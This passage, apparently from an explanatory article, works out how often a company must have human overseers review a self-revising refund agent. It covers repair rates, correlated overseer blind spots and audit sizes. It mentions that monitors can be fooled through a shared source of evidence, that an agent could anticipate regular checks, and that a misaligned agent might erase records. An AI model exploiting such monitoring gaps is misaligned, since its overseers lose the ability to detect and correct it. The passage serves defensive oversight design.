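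A planted fault should count as repaired only if the agent follows the policy again afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of them, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The systems typically changed their next action but kept the false information that caused the problem. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often repairs succeed, but a company that counted flags as repairs would have greatly overestimated how well these systems correct errors.

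Suppose the refund company's overseers repair 80 of 100 planted faults and damage none of 1,500 sound revisions. The measured repair rate is 80%, and the harmful correction rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence.

### Testing the overseers together

The company may also want a second overseer, which is useful to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, people rejected only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's errors had been independent of the classifier's, the share would have been 90.5%.

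Suppose the refund company's two overseers each miss 20 of the 100 planted faults, including 12 that both miss. Together they catch 88% of the faults, compared with an expected 96% if their errors were independent.

The company should also find out which records each overseer relies on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Zanolini's study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors involved a shared source of evidence. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

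### Calculating the frequency

The formula for the long-run misaligned share, *m*, was

*m* = (*p* + *q* · *f*) / (*p* + *q* · *f* + *q* · *d*).

To find the check frequency, *q*, multiply both sides by the denominator:

*m* · *p* + *m* · *q* · *f* + *m* · *q* · *d* = *p* + *q* · *f*.

Collecting the terms that contain *q* gives

*q* · (*m* · *d* − (1 − *m*) · *f*) = (1 − *m*) · *p*,

and therefore

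*q* = (1 − *m*) · *p* / (*m* · *d* − (1 − *m*) · *f*).

For the refund agent, this is

0.98 × 0.001 / (0.02 × 0.8 − 0.98 × 0.002) = 0.00098 / 0.01404 ≈ 7%.

The company needs to check about 14 of the 200 revisions each week. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the checks:

| Repair rate | Harmful correction rate | Share of revisions to check | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 7% | 14 |
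| 50% | 0.2% | 12% | 24 |
| 39% | 0.2% | 17% | 34 |
| 8% | 0.2% | No frequency is enough | – |
| 80% | 2% | No frequency is enough | – |
| 88% | 0.4% | 7% | 14 |

The 39% and 8% are the average and lowest rates at which participants fixed defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The denominator is negative in the two impossible cases because the floor, *f* / (*f* + *d*), is about 2.4%, which is above the target. The last row adds the second overseer with shared errors and assumes that either overseer can correct the agent alone, which doubles the harmful correction rate. The extra repairs and the extra damage nearly cancel out, so the company would pay for twice as much reviewing and still need about as many checks.

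The formula assumes the company picks revisions at random. About nine evenly spaced checks a week would be enough, but an agent could predict a regular schedule more easily.

A plan with exactly 14 checks leaves no room for error in the estimates. If reviewers repair 80 of 100 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident only that the true repair rate is above about 72%, and at 72% it needs 16 checks. If it checks 20 revisions a week, it can meet the target with a repair rate as low as 59%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting a break-even figure like this so that everyone knows how good the reviewers have to be.

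Evidence about harmful corrections is the most expensive to collect. The next table keeps the fault rate at 0.1% and the repair rate at 80%, and uses the 95% limit on the harmful correction rate:

| Sound revisions reviewed without damage | Harmful correction rate could be as high as | Checks needed per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | No number is enough |
| 200 | 1.5% | 137 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 31 |
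| 600 | 0.5% | 18 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 14 |

A test on only 100 sound revisions is too small to show that any amount of checking will work, even if the overseers make no mistakes. Each of the company's three limits also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%.

### How long a fault lasts

The average lifetime of a fault is a poor guide to what one fault can do before someone repairs it, because some last much longer. With 14 checks a week and a repair rate of 80%, a fault lasts about 18 revisions on average, or 15 hours if the agent works around the clock. The chance that it survives three independent checks is 0.2³ = 0.8%. About one fault in 100 lasts more than 80 revisions, or nearly three days.

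Christiano's formal version of the low-stakes condition requires the largest loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before correction, to be small compared with everything at stake. If a misaligned refund agent can waste at most $50 per revision, an average fault costs up to $900 and one that lasts 80 revisions costs up to $4,000, which many companies could absorb.

More faults survive if the overseers have the same blind spot at every check. Suppose they always miss the same tenth of faults and repair eight-ninths of the others at each check. The average repair rate at the first check is still 80%, but 10.1% of faults now survive three checks instead of 0.8%. After a year, or 10,400 revisions, there is a 65% chance that the agent has at least one fault from the blind spot, so the plan cannot meet the 2% target.

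If the company restored a trusted version of the agent every week, the agent would have a fault from the blind spot only about 1% of the time. That is half of the 2% allowance, so the company would also have to run its ordinary checks more often. After each restoration, it would lose the week's useful revisions or have to approve them again.

An agent can meet the target and still be too dangerous to use. At these rates, the refund agent becomes misaligned about 12 times a year. If one in 100 of those episodes immediately led it to erase the customer records, the chance of losing them would be about 11% a year, even with the agent aligned 98% of the time. More checks after revisions would hardly reduce this risk because the damage happens before the check. The company should remove the agent's power to erase records, or require approval before it erases any.

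### How much review deployed agents get

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, takes its figures on human review from two other studies. One is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the survey of deployed systems mentioned earlier. Not everyone answered every question, so the 68% figure for systems that run for at most ten steps comes from 60 answers, and the 74% figure for human evaluation from 31. In the same survey, 47% of systems ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened.

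Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed have a language model score each output. They send low-scoring outputs to experts and also review a random sample of high-scoring ones. This is close to what the refund company needs, since the random sample can expose mistakes that received high scores. But 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test cases with known answers, which makes a repair rate hard to measure. The data are from 2025, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

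Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records. They accepted an audit if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent it to a clinician. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Both shares are far above the refund company's 7%, although its 98% target looks much stricter. The audit agents got more than a quarter of cases wrong on their own, whereas only one revision in 1,000 makes the refund agent misaligned. The results depend on an assumption about how often clinicians resolve the cases they receive.

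Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%, but experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A model made the classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers did to supervise their agents.

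On these figures, people are involved in far more than 7% of what agents do. But most of this involvement concerns single actions, while the refund company has to compare a changed agent with its policy. A person who approves one payment can't tell from it that the agent has rewritten its rule for the next one.

Involvement can also be superficial. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the commands were probably safe. But if the refund company's overseers repaired only 13.6% of faults, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the company could not meet its target even by checking every revision. If those overseers never made a harmful correction, it would still need 72 checks a week.

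Careful checking looks manageable by comparison. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 20 checks take 3.6 hours a week, while checking all 200 revisions would take 36 hours. Real revisions could take longer to review than these small programming tasks.

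### Noticing when the estimates are out of date

With 20 checks a week, the company should expect about three repairs per quarter. Seven or more would happen by chance less than 5% of the time and would suggest that the fault rate has risen. But this test is weak, because even if the fault rate doubled, the company would see seven or more repairs in only about a third of quarters.

Repair counts don't reveal falling vigilance, so the company should also keep planting about two faults a week, or roughly 100 a year, which is enough to repeat the original test. The company can also track how long reviews take. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix. Time was a better guide than confidence, so a reviewer who starts finishing much faster than usual may be missing more faults.

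A direct audit would test all the estimates at once. Independent experts could examine the agent at randomly chosen times, far enough apart that one fault rarely affects two samples. If they found the agent aligned in all 149 samples, the company could be 95% confident that it was misaligned less than 2% of the time. However, a plan with 20 checks a week should leave the agent misaligned about 1.5% of the time, and at that rate it would pass the audit only 11% of the time. The company would need a much larger sample, or a plan that keeps the agent's misaligned time well below the target.

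Some changes, such as a different underlying model, a new kind of task or an amended refund policy, should trigger a new test immediately. A rule change can make an agent unsafe even if the agent itself stays the same, as happened in the permission experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Until the new results are in, the company can stop the agent from revising itself and require a person to approve its payments.
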